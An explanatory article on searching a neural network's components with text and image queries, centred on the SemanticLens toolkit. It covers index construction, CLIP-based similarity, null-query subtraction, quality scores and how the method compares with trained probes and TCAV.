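# Text Probing and Image Probing: Searching a Neural Network's Components with Words and Pictures

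## What it means to search a network's components

Text probing and image probing find the parts of a trained neural network that respond to a concept. The user types a short description, or supplies one or more pictures, and a program ranks the network's parts by how well they match. The names come from SemanticLens, an open-source vision-model toolkit that the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin published in 2025. Researchers run similar searches on language models, usually through public databases such as Neuronpedia, which hold written descriptions of a model's features.

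Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, searched ResNet50v2, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, for "watermark". The top-ranked neurons respond to watermarks and to other text laid over photographs. ImageNet has no "watermark" category, but the network developed these neurons in training, presumably because watermarks appear more often on pictures of some things than of others. A classifier that relies on watermarks can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and it may misclassify the same kind of picture when the watermark is missing.

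### Components and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of many small calculations called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer below, weights them, adds them up and passes on a single number, called its activation. Different photographs produce different sets of activations. Saying that a neuron "responds to watermarks" means only that its activation is high for pictures with a watermark and low for most others.

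Many image classifiers, including ResNet50v2, are convolutional, meaning they repeat one calculation at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations, which engineers call a channel. Interpretability researchers often say "neuron" for a channel. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) do so explicitly in *CLIP-Dissect*, and they average the grid when they need one number per picture.

Single neurons may not be the right place to look, because a network could spread every concept over a whole layer, so that no neuron meant anything alone. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection*, using a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. They rotated the axes of its last convolutional layer, which replaced each of the 256 channels with a random mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, and with a matching correction in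 a later layer, the network would classify exactly as before. If all directions in the layer were equally meaningful, the mixtures should have matched about as many human concepts as the original channels did. They matched 80% fewer, so in that network at least, the original channels were a better place to look for concepts than random mixtures of them.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the term strictly. Two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and intervening on those activations must change the behaviour associated with both concepts. In practice, people often call a neuron polysemantic based on the large activations alone. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is that a network may have more concepts to represent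 than it has neurons. Dreyer and colleagues offer the same explanation for the higher polysemanticity they measured in narrow networks such as ResNet18.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the crowding. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines it, a sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input while keeping most of its hidden units near zero. Its input here is the list of activations $h$ from one layer of the model under study, and it rebuilds that list approximately as a weighted sum:

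$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction in the layer's activations that stays fixed across inputs, while each $f_i$ is a number that depends on the input. There are usually many more directions than neurons, but for any one input only a few of the $f_i$ are far from zero. Together, $d_i$ and $f_i$ make up a sparse-autoencoder feature, and $f_i$ is the feature's activation. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing, whereas a neuron may stand for several, but this aim is only partly met. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model or may be illusory.

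A component is anything in a network that has its own activation, such as a neuron, a channel or a sparse-autoencoder feature. Search works much the same way on all of them. Dreyer and colleagues worked with neurons but point out that their method also applies to sparse autoencoders.

### Matching words to pictures

A classifier's neurons have no text labels, so searching them with words requires an embedding model, a separate network that turns texts and images into vectors (lists of numbers) that a program can compare. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on a huge number of captioned images, raising the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowering the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. After this training, the word "watermark" and a watermarked photograph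 should get vectors that point in roughly the same direction.

The standard measure of "the same direction" is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the angle between the vectors $a$ and $b$, but not on their lengths. In text probing, $a$ is the vector of the query and $b$ is a vector that represents one component, usually the average embedding of the pictures that activate it most. The program computes this similarity for every component and sorts the components by it. Image probing works the same way, except that $a$ is the embedding of a picture or, when the user supplies several, the average of their embeddings, according to the SemanticLens documentation.

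The search therefore involves two networks, and it is easy to confuse which one a result is about. The classifier determines which pictures represent a neuron, and CLIP measures how closely those pictures match the word. If CLIP represents a concept badly, the search will do badly on that concept, even if a neuron in the classifier responds very selectively to it.

### Labelling and search

A table can hold the similarity score between every component and every concept, with a row for each component and a column for each concept. Searching for a concept means picking the components with the highest scores in its column, whereas labelling a component means picking the concept with the highest score in its row as the description. An early release page, SemanticLens' *A package for mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI model*, has an example of each. A labelling command attaches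 "brown vegetation" to neuron 95 in layer 3, and a search for "watermark" returns neurons 63, 21 and 362 in layer 4.

Searching and labelling can give different answers even though both use the same table. The neuron that best matches "watermark" in the whole network can still score higher on "lettering". Labelling then gives it the label "lettering", and anyone who scans the labels for watermarks will miss it.

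Labelling is useful for someone who wants an inventory of a network's components. When Dreyer and colleagues labelled the last layer of ResNet50v2, they counted 146 of its 2,048 neurons under "dog", 34 under "insect" and 32 under "food". Fraunhofer HHI (2025) compares the task to documenting an Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts whose functions engineers have to record. Nobody has written such documentation for a neural network, and labelling is a way to draft it.

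An auditor often needs to check whether a particular network has picked up a known risk. On its *SemanticLens* project page, Fraunhofer HHI suggests searching for "skin color" to investigate fairness and "watermark" to investigate the quality of the training data. Without search, the auditor can look through the components one by one. The layers at the ends of ResNet50v2's four blocks have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so looking at pictures for all 3,840 channels would take 64 hours at a minute each. According to Dreyer and colleagues, earlier researchers had found watermark neurons "more or less by chance".

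Automatic labelling saves people from examining each neuron themselves, but it can only choose from the list of labels it starts with. The same group found that some ResNet50v2 neurons that mattered for the category "ox" matched none of the prepared labels better than they matched an empty prompt, so they stayed unlabelled. One of these was neuron 800 in layer 3, which the researchers identified as a watermark neuron by looking at its pictures. Someone who suspects that a network has watermark neurons can check every neuron directly with a text query for "watermark", which takes one line of code.

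Search has the opposite weakness, since it covers only what somebody thought to ask about. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can recur across contexts and need not have any natural human description. No one can type a query for a concept without such a description. Image probing helps a little, because a user can supply pictures of an odd texture without knowing what to call it, but the user must still have noticed the texture. For risks that nobody has foreseen, an inventory that includes unlabelled components is a better starting point than search.

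### Trained probes and concept activation vectors

Most of the interpretability literature uses "probing" to mean a different method, and the shared name causes confusion. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account. A researcher runs labelled examples through a model, records one layer's activations, and trains a separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well, the layer contains information about the property.

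Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes to predict a picture's category from the activations at different layers of an image classifier. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The probes were linear, so each computed a weighted sum of the layer's activations for every category, and training them did not change the model. On ResNet-50, the share of pictures that the probes misclassified fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, and it rarely rose from one probe to the next.

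Text probing trains nothing and needs no labelled examples. Its bigger difference from a trained probe is that it returns a list of particular neurons or features, while a trained probe reads a whole layer at once and gives one result for the layer. The two methods can give different results. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the error in a reconstructed angle with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but no single sparse-autoencoder feature passed the tests for the same quantity. The layer contained the information, but a search over those features could easily have missed it.

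A successful probe proves less than it seems to. Belinkov's main objection is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe may pick up information that the model never uses. Alain and Bengio found that even the untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network, with random weights, reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Concept activation vectors are a close relative of the trained probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced them along with a test called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (some of the experiments used only 30 images) and a second set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets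 produce in one layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary between them is the concept activation vector for "striped". The test then measures how the zebra output $z$ changes when the layer's activations $h(x)$ for a picture $x$ move slightly along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla z(h(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. A set of random pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random sets, and keep only concepts whose scores are consistent.

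Unlike text and image probing, TCAV needs negative examples. It returns a direction that may mix every neuron in the layer, so it doesn't give an analyst a specific neuron to inspect or switch off. But it does measure whether an output is sensitive to the concept, and a similarity ranking contains no information about that.

Dreyer and colleagues also object that TCAV and trained probes leave unexamined any part of the model outside the analyst's chosen concepts. The objection is fair, but it also applies to a single text query. Their toolkit adds an index of every component, so a user can list and inspect those that matched nothing.

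### From Network Dissection to SemanticLens

Methods for searching a network's components grew out of methods for labelling them. In 2017, Network Dissection compared each channel's activation grid with hand-drawn outlines of 1,197 visual concepts, and counted the channel as a detector for a concept if their overlap exceeded 4% of their union. This worked only for concepts that annotators had outlined pixel by pixel. In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect removed the need for annotation by using CLIP to score pictures against words, so the vocabulary could be any list of words. With the 20,000 most common English words, it labelled every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. SemanticLens appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that August. It gave each component its own vector, so users could look up a concept with an ordinary database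 query.

### Three families of search

Text and image probing belong to a family of methods that compare embeddings. Once the component vectors exist, a query takes almost no computation and doesn't require running the network under study again. However, a component's vector reflects only the few examples that activate it most.

Another family of methods runs inputs with and without the concept through the model, records how strongly each component responds, and ranks components by how well their activations follow the concept. This measures the network's behaviour more directly, but the rankings can easily mislead when concepts occur together. Dreyer and colleagues observe that a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes will activate very similarly on pictures of faces.

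The remaining family of methods searches written labels, and is common for language models, where sparse autoencoders produce very many features. A person or, more often, another language model first writes a short description of each feature, and the search matches the query against those descriptions. A feature with a wrong or vague description is hard to find, even if it responds to what the query describes.

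## Building an index of components

Before anyone can search a network, a program has to build an index, a table with one vector for every component. The choices made in building the index limit what any later query can find. Readers can try the live demo hosted by Fraunhofer HHI without building an index themselves.

### Layers, pictures and activations

The user first decides which layers to index. For ResNets, Dreyer and colleagues record the output of each of the four blocks. The early blocks contain relatively more components for colours and textures, and the later ones more for animals and objects.

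Text labels work poorly on the early blocks. In a labelling test, the researchers scored each label from 0 to 1 by how strongly the neuron responded to computer-generated pictures of the labelled concept. In the last block of ResNet50v2, with labels from the Broden dataset, SemanticLens labels averaged 0.448 and random labels 0.086. In the first block the averages were 0.534 and 0.505, so the chosen labels were barely better than random ones. The researchers suspect that the available labels don't suit neurons that early in the network. A text query will still return a top-ranked neuron there, but the result is unreliable.

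The user also picks a dataset, which should contain the concepts people might search for. If a neuron responds to X-rays and the dataset has none, the index will represent that neuron by whatever else activates it a little. Dreyer and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures for most of their work. They could also have generated artificial pictures that maximise a neuron's activation, but they preferred real ones because artificial ones often look unlike anything in the training data.

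The program then runs every picture through the network and records each component's activation. For a convolutional channel, it pools the grid of activations into one number. Taking the mean favours patterns that fill the picture, such as grass, while taking the maximum favours a strong response anywhere. The researchers repeated the labelling test with different settings, and their results don't support their description of mean pooling as a slight but consistent improvement. Across six combinations of embedding model and prompt wording, the mean did better in three and worse in three, and no difference exceeded 0.012, well within the standard errors. For a small mark in the corner of a picture, the maximum seems at least as sensible.

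Vision transformers need an extra step. These networks cut a picture into tiles and process a vector, called a token, for each tile. In a ResNet, a function called a ReLU replaces negative activations with zero, so a low activation only means that the pattern is missing. The transformers in this study have no ReLU before their last layer, so their neurons can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, and either may represent a concept. Dreyer and colleagues therefore index each transformer neuron twice, once with the pictures that give its highest activations and once with those that give its lowest. If a search returns the second entry, anyone who later tests the neuron should expect its activation to fall when the concept appears.

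### How many examples to keep

For each component $k$, the program keeps the $m$ pictures in the dataset $D$ that activate it most and crops each one to the part that mattered. The results are the component's concept examples:

$$E_k=\{\mathrm{crop}_k(x) : x\in \mathrm{top}_m(k,D)\}$$

The default for ImageNet is $m=30$, or 0.06% of the 50,000 pictures, so a component's moderate responses leave no trace in the index.

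Dreyer and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 examples. On ResNets, the label score rose steeply up to about 15 examples and levelled off at around 20. On VGG networks, an older convolutional family, scores fell as examples were added with maximum pooling, but stayed fairly level with mean pooling and a suitable embedding model. The researchers guess that VGG neurons respond to less coherent sets of pictures, so each additional example blurs the result. They suggest weighting examples by activation but leave that for future work.

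For small datasets, it is better to keep fewer examples per component, because few pictures activate each one strongly. For a skin-cancer classifier with only 2,533 test images, Dreyer and colleagues kept 20 per neuron and checked that the twentieth still produced, on average, more than 40% of the neuron's highest activation. This check is worth repeating on any new dataset, since it takes almost no computation once the activations are saved to disk.

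### Cropping with concept relevance propagation

A picture that activates a watermark neuron may show a large dog with a faint watermark across it. An embedding of the whole picture would mostly represent the dog. SemanticLens therefore crops each picture using concept relevance propagation (CRP), a method that estimates which pixels caused a particular component to activate.

CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a number somewhere in the network and works backwards. At each layer it divides a neuron's score among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed. In its basic form, a lower neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$ receives

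$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to the upper neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the upper neuron's score. Repeating this down to the input gives every pixel a score. To crop a picture for a channel, CRP starts from the largest value in that channel's grid. The program blurs the resulting heatmap and cuts out the part of the picture that contains every value above 1% of the maximum.

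A cut-off of 1% rarely removes anything that mattered to the component, but it can leave a good deal of background in the crop. The published figures also darken pixels below 2% of the maximum, so their crops look cleaner than the ones in the index. The embedding model receives the crops without this mask because partly blacked-out pictures may be unlike its training data.

The evidence that cropping helps is indirect, because the experiments on settings didn't include a run without it. The researchers cite results on Paco, a dataset with labels for object parts such as mug handles. SemanticLens scored higher on Paco than CLIP-Dissect, which uses uncropped pictures, for four of five networks. Cropping is a plausible reason, because a handle takes up so little of the picture. But CLIP-Dissect scored higher for all five networks with Broden's labels, and the two methods differ in more than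 cropping, so the comparison doesn't show how much cropping contributes.

CRP was not available for vision transformers when the paper appeared, so Dreyer and colleagues instead enlarge the grid of the neuron's activations over the tiles to the size of the picture and use it as the heatmap. This shows where the neuron was active, which may not be the part of the picture that activated it, because a transformer moves information between tiles. Crops for transformer neurons are therefore less reliable.

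The SemanticLens package offers several ways of collecting examples, from plain activation to cropping by attribution. Its quickstart code uses the activation-based collector, so anyone who wants to reproduce the published procedure has to choose the cropping option instead.

### Choosing an embedding model

The embedding model $F$ turns each crop into a vector, and the mean of these vectors is the component vector:

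$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

With 30 examples for each of the 3,840 channels at the ends of ResNet50v2's blocks, the program has to crop and embed 115,200 pictures. It only has to do this once, because the toolkit can save the result. According to the SemanticLens documentation, the saved index for a layer is a three-dimensional array (components × examples × embedding size), and the user averages over the examples in a separate step. Keeping the array after averaging is useful because two of the quality checks described below need the individual embeddings.

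Dreyer and colleagues compared three embedding models on the labelling test, averaging over five networks and three sets of labels. With mean pooling and a prompt template around each label, the scores were:

| Embedding model | Label score (0 to 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP-S2, a lightweight CLIP model | 0.542 | 0.029 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.518 | 0.031 |
| CLIP trained on the open LAION dataset | 0.491 | 0.024 |

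The gap between the first two is smaller than either standard error, so these figures are only a weak reason to prefer MobileCLIP-S2. The ranking also depends on the labelling method, since CLIP-Dissect did best with OpenAI's CLIP. The test measured labels rather than searches, but both depend on the same similarities, and there isn't much better evidence for choosing a search model.

The model's training data matters more in specialised fields. The researchers indexed their skin-cancer classifier with WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on skin-lesion data. A dermatologist might search for "blue-white veil", a sign of melanoma, and a model trained on few captioned pictures of lesions would have little basis for matching that phrase to an image. With the specialist model, the researchers found neurons for the veil and others for things that should play no part in a diagnosis, including measurement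 scales (neuron 403), blue plasters (508) and reddened skin (272).

Some fields have no such model. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the network under study could then embed its own concept examples, although its vectors may be less well organised by meaning. An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so it would support image probing but not text probing. The same is true of DINOv2, an image-only model that the researchers used by default for the quality scores.

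### What averaging loses

Averaging the crops' vectors emphasizes what the crops have in common. If the crops for a watermark neuron show a dog, a car and a beach behind the watermark, the backgrounds partly cancel and the watermark remains. In one study, similarities between averaged vectors also agreed better with human judgements than similarities computed example by example.

It works badly for a polysemantic component. Neuron 0 in one of the VGG-13 networks that Dreyer and colleagues trained responded to both feathers and sunsets. Its component vector lies somewhere between the two concepts, and may match neither very well. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the loss. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the examples all have the embedding $u$, that the rest all have the embedding $w$, and that $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine similarity between the average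 and $u$ is then

$$\cos(\vartheta,u)=\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

If half the examples show feathers, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. If only five of the 30 do, it falls to 0.20. Embeddings of real pictures are rarely perpendicular, so the actual drop is usually smaller, but the neuron can still rank below components that are only loosely related to feathers. A user who suspects this can cluster the individual embeddings and give the component one row in the index for each cluster.

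Averaging also fails to remove a background that appears in most of the examples. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), an extension of SemanticLens, illustrates this with a neuron for cardboard boxes whose pictures often contain cats. If $c$ is the part of the embedding that belongs to the box and $f$ the part that belongs to the cat, the average is roughly

$$\vartheta\approx c+\bar\beta f$$

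where $\bar\beta$ is the average strength of the cat in the examples. Adding more pictures of cats in boxes leaves $\bar\beta$ where it was, so a search for "cat" may return a neuron that responds to boxes. The proposed remedy is to estimate the unwanted part from contrastive examples and subtract it. Because the estimate is imperfect, a full subtraction can also remove some of what belongs to the neuron, so the method has an adjustable strength $\gamma$ that the user can set below 1.

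### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

SemanticLens includes three scores that help to show where an index is weak. Clarity is the average similarity between a component's concept examples. If their embeddings are $v_1,\dots,v_m$, then

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

A clarity of 1 means that all the embeddings point in the same direction. When clarity is low, the component vector is an average of dissimilar things, so a poor match with a query is weak evidence about the component. A component with low clarity may still be useful. It may respond to something abstract that appears in very different-looking pictures, or to a texture that the embedding model doesn't represent well. High clarity can also be misleading. For example, a neuron that responds to cardboard boxes gets a higher clarity score if each of its pictures also contains a cat.

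The polysemanticity score looks for separate groups among the examples. The program sorts the embeddings into clusters, two by default, and adds up the vectors in each. With two clusters whose sums are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the definition reduces to

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos(s_1,s_2)$$

The clustering always produces two groups, even when a component has only one meaning. In that case the groups resemble each other and the score is low. The average is most likely to hide a second meaning in components with high scores.

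Redundancy describes a whole set of $n$ components. For each one, the program finds the most similar other component, and then it averages these similarities:

$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j)$$

In a layer with high redundancy, a query will probably return several near-identical hits, and looking only at the top one would miss the others. Components with similar vectors can still have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are close in meaning but may play quite different roles in classification.

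The researchers compared the measures with the judgements of more than 218 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. To test similarity, on which redundancy is based, they showed participants three groups of pictures, two from one neuron and one from another, and asked for the odd one out. To test clarity, they asked participants to rate how easily they could see a common theme in a group and to choose the clearer of two groups. To test polysemanticity, they asked participants to count the themes in a group of 20 crops. The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. On the odd-one-out task, the embeddings identified the right group more than 97% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the participants, who may have rushed because they were paid per task.

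These are good results, with some reservations. The researchers used 218 of 306 sets of answers in their analysis. In the similarity study, they discarded 49 of 108, some for low accuracy and some because the participant's confidence didn't fall as the groups became more alike. Discarding careless answers is reasonable, but the second filter selects for people whose similarity ratings follow the expected pattern, which could raise the correlation. Every neuron in the studies came from the penultimate layer of a ResNet, so the agreement may not hold for transformers or early layers. The researchers also didn't ask participants about redundancy itself.

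The scores also have no natural thresholds. One ResNet34 that the researchers trained on a small part of ImageNet had a polysemanticity score of about 92%, which doesn't mean that 92% of its neurons were polysemantic. It is safer to compare components within one network and one embedding model, and to look at the pictures for the components with the worst scores.

Someone who controls a network's training can also make the network easier to index. Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the penultimate layer's activations, which tends to reduce the number of neurons active at once. In the ResNet34, clarity rose from 45.0% to 60.2%, polysemanticity fell from 91.5% to 67.0%, and redundancy fell from 84.4% to 44.8%. The gains were smaller in a ResNet50, and redundancy rose slightly in one VGG network.

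### Comparing text with directions inside CLIP

If the network under study is CLIP itself, a sparse autoencoder trained on its final embeddings learns directions in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. A program can therefore compare a word's embedding directly with a feature's direction $d_i$, without collecting, cropping or averaging any pictures.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used this method to name features. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of captioned pictures and compared each feature's direction with a vocabulary of common single words from image captions. One feature matched "smile" with a similarity of 0.59, and the pictures and captions that activated it most were about smiling.

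Few features clearly matched a word. A feature's best match is the word with the highest similarity, so every feature gets a word even when none fits. To remove the bad matches, Zaigrajew and colleagues required a similarity above 0.42, a best word at least twice as similar as the runner-up, and only one word per feature. In their preferred autoencoder, 140 of 6,144 features passed. In other designs of the same size, between 8 and 238 features passed.

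The remaining features may still be meaningful. The vocabulary contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue could fail the test because its second-best word was a translation of its best one. Broad words cause a different problem. "Mammal" may be similar to both a cat feature and a dog feature, so a search for it can return narrower features even if the autoencoder has none for mammals in general.

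The 0.42 threshold also depends on whether the autoencoder's pre-activation bias is subtracted from the text embedding. This bias is a fixed vector that this kind of autoencoder subtracts from each embedding before it extracts features, and adds back at the end. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried subtracting it from the text embedding too, which would seem logical because the feature directions describe departures from that vector. The similarities then clustered around 0.1 and peaked at about 0.2, even for matches that they judged correct by hand. Without the subtraction, good matches scored above 0.42. More than 95% of words had the same best feature either way, so the choice hardly affects a search that only ranks features, but a threshold set for one version doesn't work for the other.

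The way CLIP arranges its embeddings also complicates comparing text with directions learned from pictures. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes how CLIP's training places a picture near its own caption but leaves pictures and texts overall in separate regions of the space, a gap the paper attributes to the training objective. This gap also affects ordinary text probing, because its component vectors are averages of image embeddings. A shift that affects all components equally doesn't change their ranking, but it makes similarities to a text query hard to compare with similarities to an image query.

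Autoencoders can make the separation worse. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) discusses the "split dictionary" that several groups have found, in which many features are active only for pictures or only for text. A word may then lead to a feature that no picture activates. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) finds that a single concept can have one direction for images and another for text, so the feature that best matches the word may not be the one the picture activates. However, the group-sparse paper proves that, under certain technical assumptions, whenever a split dictionary exists, so does an unsplit one that aligns images and text better. It also proposes a training method to find one.

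The shortcut is weaker still for features from CLIP's earlier layers, because later layers transform their directions before the final embedding. Reading an internal direction as if it were an output is known as the logit lens. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025) reports important limits on how faithfully this method reflects a component's effect on CLIP's predictions. For earlier layers, it is safer to build an index by collecting concept examples. Even for the final layer, the pictures that most activate a feature are a useful check on the word its direction matches.

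## Running a text query or an image query

Once an index exists, a text query takes six steps in the procedure that Dreyer and colleagues describe:

1. Write the concept as a short phrase, such as "watermark".
2. Place the phrase in several templates, such as "a watermark" and "an image of a close up of watermark".
3. Embed each filled template with the embedding model's text encoder, and average the results into one query vector.
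4. Embed the same templates with nothing in the gap, and average those into another vector, the null query.
5. For every component, compute the similarity to the query and subtract the similarity to the null query.
6. Sort the components by the result, and look at the concept examples of those above a threshold.

With four templates, the program embeds only eight short texts, so users can afford to try several wordings.

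### Templates

An embedding depends on the whole text, so "watermark" and "a watermark" get slightly different vectors. Averaging the embeddings of several phrasings keeps what they share, which is mostly the concept, and reduces the effect of each phrasing's wording. A filled template is probably also more like CLIP's training captions than a bare noun is.

By default, Dreyer and colleagues use four templates, which turn this query into "watermark", "watermark-like", "a watermark" and "an image of a close up of watermark". The last one suits an index made from crops. Their published searches leave out the "-like" version, and their audit of the "ox" category uses only the bare phrase and "an image of" the concept. Scores change with the templates, so anyone who reports a score should list the templates too.

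The evidence for templates comes from the labelling test described earlier. With MobileCLIP-S2 and mean pooling, the average label score was 0.497 without a template and 0.542 with one. The standard errors, 0.039 and 0.029, are large relative to the gain of 0.045, but much of that error probably reflects differences between networks and label sets, and both runs used the same ones. With templates, scores rose by between 0.037 and 0.064 for all three embedding models under both kinds of pooling. Templates therefore probably help SemanticLens, although CLIP-Dissect gained at most 0.011 from them.

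The comparison doesn't show whether four templates work better than one. Dreyer and colleagues say it tested a single template, "a photograph of a" followed by the label. But the 0.542 score is also the average of their fifteen main benchmark scores for SemanticLens, and they list the four default templates for those. The two descriptions seem to refer to the same runs, so we can't tell whether those runs used one template or four.

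### The null query

Some components match almost any text better than others do. For example, the words "an image of a close up of" are a fair description of many crops, and a component whose crops look especially like close-ups may match them whatever word comes next. The null query measures how much of the similarity comes from the wording alone. If $q$ is the query vector, $n$ the null query and $\vartheta_k$ the vector of component $k$, the alignment score is

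$$a_k=\cos(q,\vartheta_k)-\cos(n,\vartheta_k)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Component | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the null query | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

After the subtraction, B ranks first by a wide margin. A has the highest plain similarity to the query, but it matches the empty wording almost as well. A threshold of 0.025 keeps A on the list and removes C.

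Dreyer and colleagues write that subtracting the null query makes labels more faithful, and they cite the labelling test as evidence. Their formula makes this hard to accept. Labelling compares many words for one component, and the component's similarity to the null query is the same for every word. Subtracting it lowers all the scores equally, so it can't change which word scores highest, only whether that word passes a threshold. If the program followed the formula, the gain in the test came from the wording of the templates.

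The subtraction matters in a search because the program compares many components for one word, and each component has its own similarity to the null query. The reasoning is sound, but the published tests don't measure whether the subtraction puts better components at the top. A cautious user can run the search with and without the subtraction and look at the components whose rank changes the most.

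### Subtracting similarities or embeddings

The software does the subtraction differently from the paper. According to the SemanticLens documentation, the text-probing function subtracts the embedding of the empty template from the embedding of the filled one, and then computes the cosine similarity between the difference and each component vector. If $q$ and $n$ both have length 1, the result is

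$$\cos(q-n,\vartheta_k)=\frac{\cos(q,\vartheta_k)-\cos(n,\vartheta_k)}{\lVert q-n\rVert}=\frac{a_k}{\sqrt{2-2\cos(q,n)}}$$

For a given query, the denominator is the same positive number for every component, so both methods rank the components in the same order.

However, thresholds set for the paper's formula don't transfer to the library's scores. Suppose the query and the null query in the invented example have a similarity of 0.955, which makes the denominator 0.3. The library would then give A a score of 0.10, B 0.27 and C 0.03. A threshold of 0.025 removed C under the paper's formula, but C would now pass.

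The denominator also changes from one query to the next. A phrase whose embedding lies close to the null query has a small denominator, which inflates its scores. If a component has an alignment score of 0.08 for two phrases, and their denominators are 0.3 and 0.4, the library reports scores of 0.27 and 0.20. This doesn't affect a search for a single phrase, but it does affect comparisons between phrases, such as deciding whether a neuron responds to watermarks or to lettering in general.

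The two rankings match exactly only for vectors of length 1, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the function rescales the embeddings. Even if it does, the average of several templates is usually slightly shorter than 1, and the average of the empty templates may have a different length. With several templates, components with nearly equal scores could therefore swap places.

Users can also skip the null query without noticing. The function subtracts it only if the user supplies templates, and the quickstart example on the SemanticLens release page searches for "cats" and "dogs" without any. Anyone who copies that line gets plain similarities, like those in the first column of the table above. Users can likewise end up with a different embedding model from the one in the published searches, which used MobileCLIP S2, because the SemanticLens class for MobileCLIP loads S1 by default.

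### Choosing a threshold

The library returns a score for every component, and the user chooses the cut-off. The documentation's example prints the highest-scoring component as the top match for "dog", and it would do so even if the network had never seen a dog.

Dreyer and colleagues use different alignment score thresholds for different tasks. When they count how many neurons belong to categories such as animals or textures, they drop every neuron that scores below 0.025. When they trace which components lead to the "ox" output, they keep those that score at least 0.01. Elsewhere they treat any score above zero as a sign of alignment, which only requires a component to match the phrase better than it matches the empty wording.

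They don't explain why they chose 0.025 or 0.01, and the two analyses used different templates, so neither number is a good default for a new search. Both analyses also assign labels, whereas the published searches show the ten best components without applying a threshold.

A more dependable way to set a threshold is to go down the sorted list, looking at each component's concept examples, until the pictures stop showing the concept. The score at that point is a reasonable cut-off for that query, index and set of templates. If the first component's pictures don't show the concept, lowering the threshold won't help. A high score doesn't prove that a component represents the concept, since with thousands of components some will match a phrase by chance.

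### Image queries

An image query uses one or more pictures of the concept instead of a phrase. The SemanticLens image-probing function embeds the pictures, averages the embeddings if there are several, and compares the result with every component vector. It doesn't use templates, and its documentation doesn't describe a null query.

The image-probing function averages a list of pictures into one query, while the text-probing function treats each phrase in a list as a separate query with its own scores. A list of three dog pictures and three cat pictures therefore produces one search for whatever dogs and cats have in common, rather than separate searches for dogs and cats.

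A single picture shows more than the concept being searched for. For example, searching for watermark neurons with a watermarked photograph of a beach may return beach neurons. Averaging the embeddings of several watermarked pictures helps, but only if their backgrounds are unrelated. Suppose each embedding is the sum of the same watermark part and a different background part, and the background parts are perpendicular to one another and equally long. The average of $m$ such embeddings keeps the watermark part in full, while the background shrinks to $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its original length. Four pictures halve it and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. If every picture shows a beach, the average also keeps what the beaches have in common, so the search may still return beach neurons.

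The best query pictures therefore share only the concept being searched for. Cropping them to that concept should also help, because the component vectors come from crops.

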